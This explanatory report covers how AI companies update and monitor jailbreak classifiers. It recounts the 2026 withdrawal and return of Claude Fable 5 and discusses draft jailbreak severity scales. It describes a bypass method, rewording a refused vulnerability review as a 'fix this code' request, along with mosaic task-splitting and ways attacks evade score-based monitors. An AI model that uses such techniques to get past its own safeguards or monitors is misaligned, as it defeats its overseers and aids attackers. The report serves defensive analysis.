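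The company therefore adds 1,000 harmless scripts to the training data, and the next version blocks six of the 500. *PatchBench* (2026) tests for the same kind of local damage in repairs to a language model's internal activity. It starts from prompts that were shown to draw harmful answers, so testers can check whether a repair removed the harmful behaviour and what it broke nearby.

At the first stage of the release, the new filter handles 100,000 exchanges a day and should block about 50. Chance alone would rarely push the daily count above 71, which is three standard deviations higher. One day of data is therefore enough to detect a large rise in false positives, but it provides almost no information about misses, because only about one harmful exchange a day passes through. The company has to measure misses with deliberate attacks.

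Rolling back the filter takes minutes if the company has kept the old version, but the radio-play jailbreak then works again. Peng and colleagues found text patterns inferior to retraining, but the patterns can stop close copies of the jailbreak while engineers work on a better version.

### What retraining forgets

The company retests earlier attacks because retraining can make a filter worse at what it already does well. Tehabsim and colleagues found that training a detector on examples of one family of attacks lowered its average performance on eleven others.

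*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of updating a small filter, using ten kinds of attack. Full retraining adjusts all of the filter's weights, while a lighter method called LoRA leaves them unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. With either method, the filter typically caught every held-out example of the new attack, though LoRA sometimes learned less, catching 90% in its worst case. The filter forgot less with LoRA, scoring 85% F1 on ordinary prompts, compared with 80% after full retraining.

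The team also updated a single filter for each of the ten attacks in turn. When every round used all the available examples, detection reached 100% for each attack. When each round stopped once detection of the current attack reached 95%, detection of two attacks ended at 86% and 92%. Yang and colleagues conclude that these two, which disguise a request by encoding or translating it, need more updates. The stopping rule was also unreliable because each test set had only 50 prompts, so a filter that caught 48 of them could have a true detection rate from about 87% to 99%.

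All the examples in these updates were attacks, and the harmless test prompts were in plain language. The results therefore don't show whether the filter learned to recognise disguised harmful requests or just blocked any prompt that used the disguise, as the first radio-play repair did.

### Sangfor's self-updating filter

Ming and colleagues describe a system that has done most of the work of updating Sangfor's commercial filter since April 2026. The filter is a language model with 1.7 billion parameters that screens both requests and answers. Programs carry out the updates, but staff decide when an update starts and take over if the system fails twice.

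Two things can start an update. One is a new jailbreak technique, for which staff write a description and collect at least 30 examples. The other is a kind of harmful content that the filter never learned about. Customers report most of these, but the system also looks for them by comparing each conversation with the ten most similar ones in the training data:

novelty = average of (1 − similarity) over the ten nearest training examples

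It sets aside conversations that score higher than 99% of the training examples and groups them by subject. Once a group has 30 conversations, staff decide whether it represents a new harm, a harmless change in what customers ask, or noise.

Several language models then write about 4,000 examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new jailbreak technique, they apply the same disguise to both halves, so the filter can't succeed by blocking the disguise. For a new subject, the harmless half is also about that subject, such as requests for material that discourages gambling.

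Next, the system runs the current filter eight times on each example. It keeps every example that the filter misclassified in any run or was uncertain about, along with a smaller number of easy ones. Training without the easy examples lowered the F1 score by 8 to 9 points in two test cases.

Each update trains a new filter from the original base model on everything kept so far, so a bad version leaves nothing behind when the company discards it. The system accepts or rejects the result by its F1 scores:

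- at least 95% on the new threat, and no earlier threat down by more than 5 points: release
- below 90% on the new threat: write new examples
- anything else: run an extra round of training that concentrates on remaining mistakes, then test again

The F1 scores of six successive updates show both how far a repair carries over to other threats and how much the filter forgets.

| Threat, in order of update | Original filter | Just before its own update | Just after | After all six updates |
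|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7% | 72.7% | 96.7% | 96.2% |
| Misinformation about territorial sovereignty | 21.6% | 24.6% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0% | 70.0% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Help with gambling | 52.4% | 60.0% | 98.6% | 98.2% |
| Role-play | 84.1% | 87.3% | 98.4% | 97.9% |
| Requests disguised as mathematics | 58.0% | 68.7% | 97.0% | 97.0% |

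Updating the filter against one threat helped only a little against others. Five updates for other threats raised its score on mathematical disguises by about 11 points, and the update aimed at those disguises added another 28. Updates helped much more against different versions of the same technique. On versions of the three jailbreak techniques that the team reproduced from academic papers, the final filter scored between 92% and 97%, up from between 71% and 82%.

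The filter's score on each threat fell by no more than 0.6 points after the update for that threat, so forgetting was slight. On six general safety tests, five scores rose and the other fell by 0.2 points. The acceptance rule would have allowed much larger losses, because it compares each version only with the one before. The score on a threat could fall by 5 points in every round and the filter would still pass, so a fixed minimum score for each threat would be safer.

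The role-play update mostly corrected false positives. The original filter caught 97% of harmful role-play but blocked 67% of harmless role-play, while the updated filter blocks under 2% of harmless role-play. Anthropic likewise retrained Claude Fable 5's biology classifier to block fewer harmless questions.

An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. Between April and June 2026 the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on an attack in a language with little training text, because the models that write the examples are weak in such languages. It also can't yet handle harm spread over several turns of a conversation.

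These results are good evidence that a company can repair a filter quickly without ruining it. They don't measure how long a repair lasts, because the tests used collected examples and nobody attacked each new version. The same caution applies to *GuardrailAgent* (2026), a newer self-updating design with a reported F1 score of 95.8%.

Ming and colleagues have a person approve each update, partly because automatic updating gives attackers another target. *Rapid Poison* shows that attackers can contaminate the training data of a rapid-response system so that the updated filter blocks harmless text or lets jailbreaks through.

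### Noticing that traffic has changed

A filter can also become outdated without anyone reporting an attack. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of prompts from early 2023 and ran it on prompts from the next nine months. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over that time. They then retrained it every week on its own verdicts, without new human labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the retrained detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with about 4% for the unchanged one. Retraining weekly on correct labels did no better than retraining on the detector's own verdicts.

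Retraining a detector on its own verdicts can work if each new jailbreak resembles an old one closely enough for the detector to flag it. If the detector scores an entirely new jailbreak as harmless, retraining on that verdict reinforces the mistake. The study's task was also fairly easy. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks came from 76 texts on one website, which the team sampled by popularity, and the study assumed that attackers weren't trying to evade the detector.

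Another approach is to monitor the filter's scores for drift. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with scores from an earlier, normal period, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

D = the largest value of |F_now(x) − F_before(x)| over all scores x

F(x) is the share of texts that score x or less. If 95% of earlier texts scored 0.2 or less but only 60% of the latest ones do, D is at least 0.35. The monitor raises an alarm when D exceeds a level it rarely reaches in normal traffic. It needs no labels, which helps because a company usually doesn't know in real time which verdicts were wrong.

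In a small test, Leong fed the monitor 500 harmless prompts followed by real jailbreak prompts from public collections. It caught 17 of 20 simulated shifts, after 32.6 prompts on average. In the main experiment, which covered four classifiers and five kinds of change, the monitor passed 694 of 800 runs (87%). Leong corrected the study after it first appeared in June 2026, and these are the corrected figures. All 106 failures were false alarms, either before the change or on a matching stream without one.

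These simulated shifts were far more abrupt than a company is likely to see, since the traffic switched all at once from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. In a simulation where only part of the traffic changed, the monitor caught 80% of shifts only when about 20% of prompts changed. A method that adds up small deviations over time needed a change in only 4% of prompts, but took about 930 prompts to raise an alarm. In the invented company's traffic, a hundredfold increase in harmful exchanges would bring them to 0.1% of the total.

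The monitor did worst on attacks tuned against the classifier it monitored, missing them in 38 of 40 runs. A successful attack of this kind gives harmful text the same score as harmless text, so the scores show nothing unusual. Comparing the results of two classifiers can help. Leong took 49 prompts that had got past one classifier and checked whether a second gave a different result. The best second classifier exposed 46 of them. But when the attacker had full access to two closely related classifiers and attacked both, 6 of 13 prompts that both had originally scored as harmful got past both.

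Harmless variety in prompts also causes false alarms. When Leong mixed in harmless prompts from other sources, such as creative writing and computer code, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the alarm threshold on the mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6%. Monitoring of this kind is therefore better suited to spotting large changes in ordinary use, such as a new group of customers, than to finding a few skilled attackers, which requires looking at which users send which prompts. Large changes in ordinary use can make a filter's measured false positive rate out of date.

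### Patterns across requests and accounts

Someone searching for a jailbreak accumulates failed attempts. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, an innocent user with 200 exchanges a month should be blocked about once in ten months. False positives don't occur at random, however. Random errors would almost never block such a user five times in one month, but a toxicology student might be blocked five times in an afternoon. A count of blocks is therefore a reason to review an account, but not to ban it.

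An attacker can avoid such counts by spreading 1,000 attempts over 1,000 accounts. Each account then has only one block, which is hard to notice among the about 5,000 false alarms the invented company's filter produces each day. But the 1,000 flagged texts closely resemble each other, which the company can see only by comparing flagged exchanges across accounts, much as Sangfor's system groups unusual conversations.

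In February 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute showed that automated attacks can get past the strongest deployed classifiers but trigger many flags in the process. The institute advises developers to look for suspicious patterns across traffic as well as judge single exchanges.

This work can happen after the user has received the answer, so the company can use slower and more accurate models. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report describes this offline monitoring as a way to find jailbreaks in use and estimate how often people discover new ones. The delay is acceptable if an attacker needs weeks of help, which is the case Anthropic mainly plans for, but much less acceptable if a few answers are enough.

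Like account bans, monitoring across accounts does little against an attacker who practises on a copy of the filter elsewhere.

### Where new attacks come from

Companies pay people and run programs to look for new jailbreaks so that they don't learn about every one from its victims. Internal teams know how the filter works and can start testing a new version the day it is ready. But these teams are small, and before Sangfor automated its updates, its staff could handle only three or four new threats a month. People who work alongside a filter's designers may also share the designers' assumptions about what an attack looks like.

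Automated red-teaming is better suited to regression tests, because a program can rerun every known attack against every new version overnight. It is weaker at inventing attacks, and Nasr and colleagues found that human competitors broke scenarios that the study's attack program could not. *DARWIN* (2026) criticises attack programs that rely on a fixed collection of strategies, and proposes developing an attack program and a filter together so that each adapts to the other. A developer who does this should keep testing the filter against old attacks, because the spam filter in Dalvi and colleagues' simulated game unlearned its defence against a trick whenever the spammer stopped using it.

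Bug bounties bring in outsiders with ideas the company hasn't thought of, and pay only for success. In 2025 Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. It calculated that the top payment came to $520 an hour for a skilled person who needed 50 hours, the average time for the four successful entrants in its public challenge that February. But most entrants win nothing. If four top payments were divided by the roughly 3,700 hours that everyone spent on the challenge, the rate would be about $28 an hour, which may not attract many experts.

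A company can run a bounty before it releases a filter and fix the flaws participants find before anyone else can exploit them, as Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes. Unlike ordinary traffic, the bounty's traffic comes from users known to be attacking, so Anthropic planned to run its offline monitors on it to see how many of the successful attackers they would have caught.

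None of these sources shows what criminals are using, so Anthropic also pays outside firms to search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and for stolen access to accounts with fewer restrictions. A bounty hunter's private report gives the company time to repair the filter, but a jailbreak found for sale may already have been in use for weeks.

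## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5, June to September 2026

The US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch on 9 June 2026, because researchers at Amazon had found a way past its classifiers. Anthropic had little time to repair the model, which was then offline for nearly three weeks. Anthropic and the government argued mostly about how much the bypass mattered, which a classifier's miss rate doesn't measure.

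### A launch with a wide margin

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable to the public and Mythos to a small group of organisations that use it to secure software. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards, and it set a much larger safety margin than it had for any earlier model.

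In testing before launch, a bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic also reported that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

Security practitioners noticed the margin immediately. SecurityBrief US quotes one who found that terms central to defensive work, such as CVEs (catalogue entries for known software flaws), often sent requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. The 5% figure is the share of all sessions in which a classifier triggered, rightly or wrongly, not the false positive rate, as the practitioner assumed. If 4% of sessions concerned security or biology, classifiers could interrupt every one of them and still trigger in fewer than 5% of all sessions.

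Within 48 hours of the launch, people publicly claimed to have bypassed the safeguards. Anthropic disputed the claims. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the jailbreaks disclosed to the company by 12 June as either entirely benign answers or minor findings that gave an attacker nothing specific to Mythos.

### The order of 12 June

Amazon's researchers were working separately. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said in an interview in *Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (Hendrix, 2026) that their work may have been routine. Amazon runs Anthropic's models in its own data centres and shares responsibility for their safety.

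The most detailed public description of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and reviewed the report at Anthropic's request. According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers asked Fable to review open-source code with known vulnerabilities, and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted, for security problems. Fable refused, but when they asked it to fix the code instead, it did. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test whether the fixes work.

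On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called officials in the Trump administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, Anthropic received an order that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable or Mythos, including those living in the United States and those on its staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

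The government and Anthropic describe the hours before the order differently. David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, wrote on X the next day that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). According to IAPP, a senior White House official told Politico that the controls were a last resort "after begging them for hours to work with us". A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and provided no details of the threat.

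Both versions could be largely true. By Friday evening, Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, so it had a fair idea of the government's concern. It judged the finding too minor to justify withdrawing a product. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

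The bypass may not have been the only reason for the withdrawal. Tom's Hardware cites a Semafor report that the White House also suspected a group linked to China of having accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. If the suspicion influenced the decision, repairing Fable's classifiers could have addressed only part of the government's concern.

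### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic tested severity by giving the same tasks to weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the vulnerabilities that Fable had found. In one case Fable had also written code demonstrating an exploit, and every model Anthropic tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could do the same. If these results are right, the report showed attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere.

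Moussouris goes further and denies that it was a bypass at all. Defenders need a model that can fix the flaws in a file, explain the fix and write a test for it, and she thinks Amazon's researchers asked for exactly that. Her argument is strong on the usefulness of such requests but less convincing on whether this was a bypass. Fable refused one request and granted another that required the same knowledge, so the researchers got something that the safeguards were meant to withhold. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker could use the process too, because the model has to find a flaw before it can repair it.

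Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Amazon's concern centred on demonstration code, while Moussouris describes scripts for testing patches. A script that tests a patch often tries to trigger the flaw the patch is meant to fix, so the two accounts may describe much the same code.

Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter that Stamos organised against the controls. He told Hendrix that Amazon had got Fable to find individual flaws and write individual demonstrations, but that Amazon didn't claim to have got Fable to do what makes Mythos unusual. Mythos can search a huge program for hours, find many flaws and combine them into a complete attack. Axios reported that Stamos had talked to technical staff on both sides. But nothing indicates that he had read the report, and Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had. Some of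 his comparisons are also too sweeping. He said GPT-5.5 would write complete attacks without refusing, but the UK AI Security Institute had needed six hours to find a jailbreak that made GPT-5.5 help with malicious requests of this kind.

Sacks rejected this argument. In a passage quoted in The Tribune's *US Govt's export controls on Anthropic tied to safety fix*, he wrote that Anthropic had itself promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon that needed regulation, so he found it hard to see how a jailbreak that let people operate it could not be serious. This assumes that the jailbreak gave access to what Mythos does better than other models. The public evidence suggests that it didn't, though most of that evidence comes from Anthropic or from a reviewer Anthropic chose.

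A better argument for the government's caution is that comparing Fable's answers with those of weaker models doesn't show how far the researchers' technique could have gone. They tested it on known and planted flaws, which many models can find. Someone who tried the same rewording on a large, unfamiliar program might have got work that only a Mythos-class model can do, or the classifiers might have stopped them after a few steps. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but it has not published a test on harder targets. That uncertainty was a good reason to test the technique urgently with Anthropic's help, but a much weaker reason to cut off every user within hours, given that the weaker models stayed online.

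### The repair and its false positives

Anthropic trained a new classifier to target the behaviour described in the report. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and officials from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, who tested the old and new safeguards, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The center is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. The government approved Mythos for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day.

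The 99% covers only the reported technique, so it says little about what a person could achieve by rewording the request again.

Blocked requests fall back to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities. Someone who repeated Amazon's experiment in July would therefore probably have got much the same answers from this weaker model. The repair adds protection only where Fable would have done better than Opus 4.8, which means on harder code than Amazon is known to have used.

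Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. The technique could in fact be blocked, but she was right that doing so would make the model less useful. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

An invented example shows why a wider margin has this effect. Suppose programmers send 98,000 ordinary coding requests and 1,900 requests for defensive security work, and attackers send 100 harmful requests. A jailbreak lowers the score of any harmful request by 0.2, and the operator can set the threshold at 0.6 or 0.4.

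| Threshold | Ordinary coding blocked (of 98,000) | Defensive work blocked (of 1,900) | Harmful blocked, no jailbreak (of 100) | Harmful blocked, with jailbreak (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100 | 500 | 98 | 60 |
| 0.4 | 1,000 | 1,300 | 100 | 98 |

If nobody used jailbreaks, lowering the threshold would be a bad trade, because it would block 1,700 more harmless requests to stop two more harmful ones. Against the jailbreak, it stops 38 more harmful requests. The two that still get through scored between 0.4 and 0.6 before the attacker disguised them, so they were already close to the harmless requests. Anthropic puts Amazon's finding in this group, so by its account the margin worked as intended.

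An operator who wants to stop those last two as well can lower the threshold again or retrain the classifier to give such requests a higher score. Anthropic retrained the classifier. Retraining can affect ordinary users less than a lower threshold would, because it changes the scores of only some requests. But programmers very often ask chatbots to fix code, and a classifier retrained to give some of these requests higher scores will tend to raise its scores for similar ones.

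A small rise in the false positive rate also matters more for an agent than for a chat. In the example, the share of ordinary coding requests blocked rises from about 0.1% to about 1%. If an agent's task takes 50 steps and each step is flagged independently, the chance that at least one harmless step sets off the classifier rises from about 5% to about 40%. paddo (2026) recalls in the blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that many users thought Fable had become less capable when it came back in July. An outside benchmarking firm took a day to find that the model's weights were unchanged and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

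### Biology: a narrower rule

Anthropic made its next large correction on 7 August, in biology. At launch, the company had blocked nearly the whole subject rather than delay the model by weeks or months to refine the classifier. For the August update, it consulted internal and external experts and described the harmless uses in much more detail in the classifier's constitution. The update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests.

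Users could now ask Fable about laboratory results, symptoms and most of what a biology student has to learn. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so professional researchers gained little. Anthropic planned a separate programme for them that checks who they are, which a classifier can't tell from the question alone. The weaker model was now Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, so rerouted requests might get better answers than in June.

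The 85% figure measures the fall in all fallbacks, which include correct blocks as well as mistakes. If there were 100 fallbacks before the update and 15 after it, and ten in each group were correct blocks, mistakes would have fallen from 90 to five, or by 94%. But part of the 85% fall could also come from dangerous requests that the new classifier misses, and Anthropic published no miss rates to rule this out.

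It also combines improvement in the classifier, meaning fewer mistakes under the same rule, with a change in the rule, which alters which blocks count as mistakes. When Fable refused to explain a blood test in June, the classifier was working as Anthropic intended, because the company had decided to block nearly all of biology. The same refusal in late August would have been an error. Anthropic says the new classifier is also better at telling harmless questions from ones with a possible dangerous use, but it gives no figure for how much this contributed.

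### Fable 5.1: finding flaws becomes allowed

On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and announced a similar correction for cybersecurity. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard’* reports 60% fewer false positives. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. These measures differ because interventions also include correct blocks, and the Axios figure may not hold for all users.

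Anthropic attributed the fall partly to a change in what Fable may do. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new model, anyone may now use Fable to find vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software. The classifiers still block searches for flaws in compiled programs, the form in which software usually reaches its users. This distinction favours defence because defenders normally have the source code of their own products and attackers often don't. But it gives little protection to open-source software, whose code attackers can also read.

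Suppose Fable 5 blocked 100 legitimate security requests and Fable 5.1 blocks 40 of them. If 35 of the original blocks were requests to find flaws in source code, the new rule would remove those 35 even if the classifier were no more accurate than before. The other blocks would fall from 65 to 40, or by 38%, and only this drop would reflect a better classifier. Anthropic doesn't publish how much of the actual reduction comes from the rule and how much from the classifier.

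Anthropic could measure this by running the old and new classifiers on the same requests and judging both by the same rule. One of its tests comes fairly close. The company sampled security-related sessions with earlier models and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones, such as those that involved repairing known flaws or responding to a break-in. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, so the improvement seems to extend beyond the requests that the new rule allowed.

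Even this may be partly due to the rule change. The old rule required the classifier to let people fix code but stop them from finding its flaws, although nobody can fix a flaw without finding it. Amazon's researchers had exploited that contradiction. Once the new rule allowed both, the classifier no longer had to distinguish between them, which should make it more accurate on similar requests.

The change also means that by September Anthropic allowed most of what Amazon had reported in June. The security company Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 on 24 files with known vulnerabilities. Its automated attacker got the model to identify flaws and, in some cases, to write inputs that demonstrate them. Anthropic counted neither as a failure, because its policy now allows both. Moussouris had argued for much the same policy in June. The new policy suggests that Anthropic no longer considers the behaviour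 dangerous enough to block. It doesn't prove that the June response was unnecessary, since Anthropic had since had three months to test the safeguards.

### What Fable 5.1 still blocks

Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers use Anthropic's January 2026 design, a probe followed by a trained language model. Anthropic trained them on harmful exchanges and on attacks written by its automated red-teamers, emphasising long tasks carried out by agents. The classifiers caught every request in a fixed test of harmful requests.

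When the classifiers block a request, most products still fall back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 is practically no more useful for cyberattacks than that older model, as long as the classifiers are not bypassed. The underlying model is far more capable. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts to turn known crashes in an old version of Firefox into working attacks, while Opus 5 succeeded in 131 of its 250. The test left out some of the browser's usual defences, so the figures overstate the danger to real users, but they show why Anthropic kept a wide safety margin when it relaxed the rule.

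The margin still hampers ordinary work. The classifiers trigger more often than those on Opus 5, and paddo points to a direct measurement of the effect. In Anthropic's own results, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. The two models have identical weights, and paddo reports that, in a footnote, Anthropic attributes the gap to the cybersecurity safeguards, although the tasks aren't about cybersecurity.

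Fable 5.1 held up about as well as Fable 5 against an automated attacker that could make 400 calls per attempt and return to an earlier point whenever the system blocked it. So relaxing the rule doesn't seem to have made the remaining restrictions easier to bypass, at least for that attacker. Human testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to reproduce attacks on publicly documented flaws, making more than 6,500 requests. They found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete working attack from Fable alone.

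The testers reported 11 possible breaks. One was permitted work. In the other ten, the testers divided a task into pieces that each looked defensive or educational, as in a mosaic prompt. Four of these produced a working attack, but only after a second, less capable model had supplied the crucial parts. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done as well without Fable's help, but it reports no comparison in which the same testers attempted the same tasks with only the weaker model. Anthropic had found no jailbreak of Fable 5.1 that reached "critical", the top level of the severity scale it had begun drafting with other companies in June.

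## Rating and reporting jailbreaks, July to December 2026

When Anthropic reported that no jailbreak of Fable 5.1 had reached "critical", the term had a draft definition, which it had lacked in June. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recounts that in June Anthropic called Amazon's finding "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", while the administration stressed that it came from a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic was describing how few tasks the jailbreak worked on, and the administration was describing who had reported it. Both descriptions could be accurate without establishing how dangerous the jailbreak was.

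Every classifier misses some attacks, and its miss rate gives the same weight to a jailbreak that produces a textbook account of a database attack as to one that produces working ransomware. The staff who receive reports need to know which jailbreaks to fix urgently, and officials need to know when a report justifies stepping in. Software companies have the same problem with ordinary security flaws, which they rate from 0 to 10 using a common standard called CVSS. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* treats the new interest in rating jailbreaks as a sign that AI companies have reached a conclusion that software security teams reached years ago.

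### Anthropic's draft scale

In early July, Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

A rater scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the points. One axis, capability gain, measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, such as scanners, public collections of exploits and other AI models. A jailbreak scores 4 on this axis if misuse would have severe consequences and the model's output either matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up an expert. The score is lower if the model produces many answers but only a few work, because the attacker then needs an expert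 to pick them out.

Breadth is the number of different targets and tasks on which the technique works, and a technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack. This axis concerns skill with language models, while capability gain concerns skill at hacking, so a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. A technique gets the top score if it is already public, and 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential.

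Adding the points makes rough sense if each point multiplies the risk by a fixed factor, because harm grows roughly in proportion both to the number of tasks and to the number of people who can attempt them. If each point tripled the risk, for example, a jailbreak with two more points for breadth and one more for discoverability would be 27 times as serious. But addition fails when capability gain is zero, because the other three scores would still add to the total even though a useless answer is harmless however many people can get it. The draft therefore stops as soon as capability gain scores 0 and rates the jailbreak CJS-0.

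Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level, and raters may use their judgement to go higher. The draft's reasons for going higher include a single output that is alarming enough by itself, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes materially worse when combined with others not yet fixed.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4. A harmless database-attack example of the kind found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

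### Log4Shell, then and now

Anthropic's draft illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a very widely used logging component. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own commands on other people's servers. In the draft's hypothetical, a jailbroken model finds the flaw that month and no other tool can. This gives the attacker a way into undefended servers worldwide, so the capability gain is large and the jailbreak rates as severe.

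In the draft's next example, somebody jailbreaks a present-day model to find the same flaw, Log4Shell. Every scanner now detects it, so the attacker gains nothing. Capability gain scores 0, which ends the calculation and gives the jailbreak a rating of CJS-0, although the model did the same thing in both cases.

The 2021 case also shows why raters need the power to raise the level. If the technique found Log4Shell and nothing else, it would score 0 for breadth, and its total could be low even though it had found one of the worst software flaws in years. The draft lists a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to raise the level, however narrow or unreliable the technique that found it.

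### Scoring the Amazon report

According to Anthropic, weaker models could do everything that Fable had done in the report that led to the export controls. If so, the capability gain is 0 and the finding rates CJS-0.

Several of the arguments from June don't affect this result. Katie Moussouris denied that Amazon's researchers had bypassed anything, but a finding with no capability gain is rated CJS-0 whether or not it involved a bypass. It also doesn't matter whether the researchers' scripts were exploits or tests of a patch, provided that small models could write them too.

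The result depends on how far the technique could have gone on harder code, which the public evidence doesn't show. If asking Fable to fix code instead of reviewing it had also exposed flaws that no other available model could find, capability gain could have scored as high as 4, and the other three axes would then have counted too. Breadth would be above 0 because the technique worked on several vulnerabilities. Rewording the request took no special skill, though the researchers needed several manual steps afterwards. Programmers routinely ask chatbots to fix code, so the technique was arguably so easy to find that it "might as well be public", which earns the top score for discoverability. Together, these scores would have given the report a much higher overall rating.

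Running the reworded request on difficult code and giving weaker models the same task would settle this dispute. The scale points to that experiment but can't settle the dispute by itself.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November. The framework closely resembles Anthropic's draft, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. Raters give each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3. Two scores, capability gain and capability scope, measure severity. The other two, ease of deployment and ease of discovery, measure likelihood. Severity and likelihood are then combined into a rating from low to critical.

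| | Anthropic's draft: lowest | Anthropic's draft: highest | Forum: 0 | Forum: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing tools | Expert-level output with severe consequences | Nothing beyond existing models or tools | As capable of attacks as the model without safeguards |
| Breadth or scope | One vulnerability | Many targets and kinds of attack | One action or target | Two or more unrelated kinds of attack |
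| Ease of use | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try | An expert must steer the model | A novice gets an automated attack |
| Ease of discovery | Months of specialist work, or kept confidential | Already public | Great expense, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The most important difference is that the Forum uses capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the rest of the rating. Two invented jailbreaks show why that might help. One is a prompt, widely shared online, that gives attackers a slight advantage and scores 1, 3, 3 and 3. The other is a technique that unlocks everything the model can do, but that only a well-funded expert team could find or use. It scores 3, 3, 0 and 0. Adding the scores gives the prompt 10 points and the more dangerous technique 6. A ceiling based on capability gain lowers the prompt's rating,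 and a floor raises the technique's. Under Anthropic's rules, a rater could raise the technique's rating but couldn't lower the prompt's.

A company should still address a jailbreak that scores 0, but the Forum leaves such cases to ordinary measures, like enforcing the platform's policies. Tom's Hardware gives the example of knocking a website offline by flooding it with traffic. Criminals already sell this as a service, so a jailbreak that helps with it scores 0 unless the resulting attack is better than what they sell. Based on Anthropic's facts, Amazon's report would also score 0 here, though the result of the same missing experiment could change that.

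As Tom's Hardware describes the Forum's capability scale, a jailbreak that removes every safeguard from a mediocre model fits both the lowest score, 0, and the highest, 3. A 0 depends on how the jailbroken model compares with other tools, while a 3 depends on how it compares with the same model without safeguards. The idea that a jailbreak offering nothing new is meaningless for the rating suggests that this one should get a 0, but raters at different companies could easily disagree.

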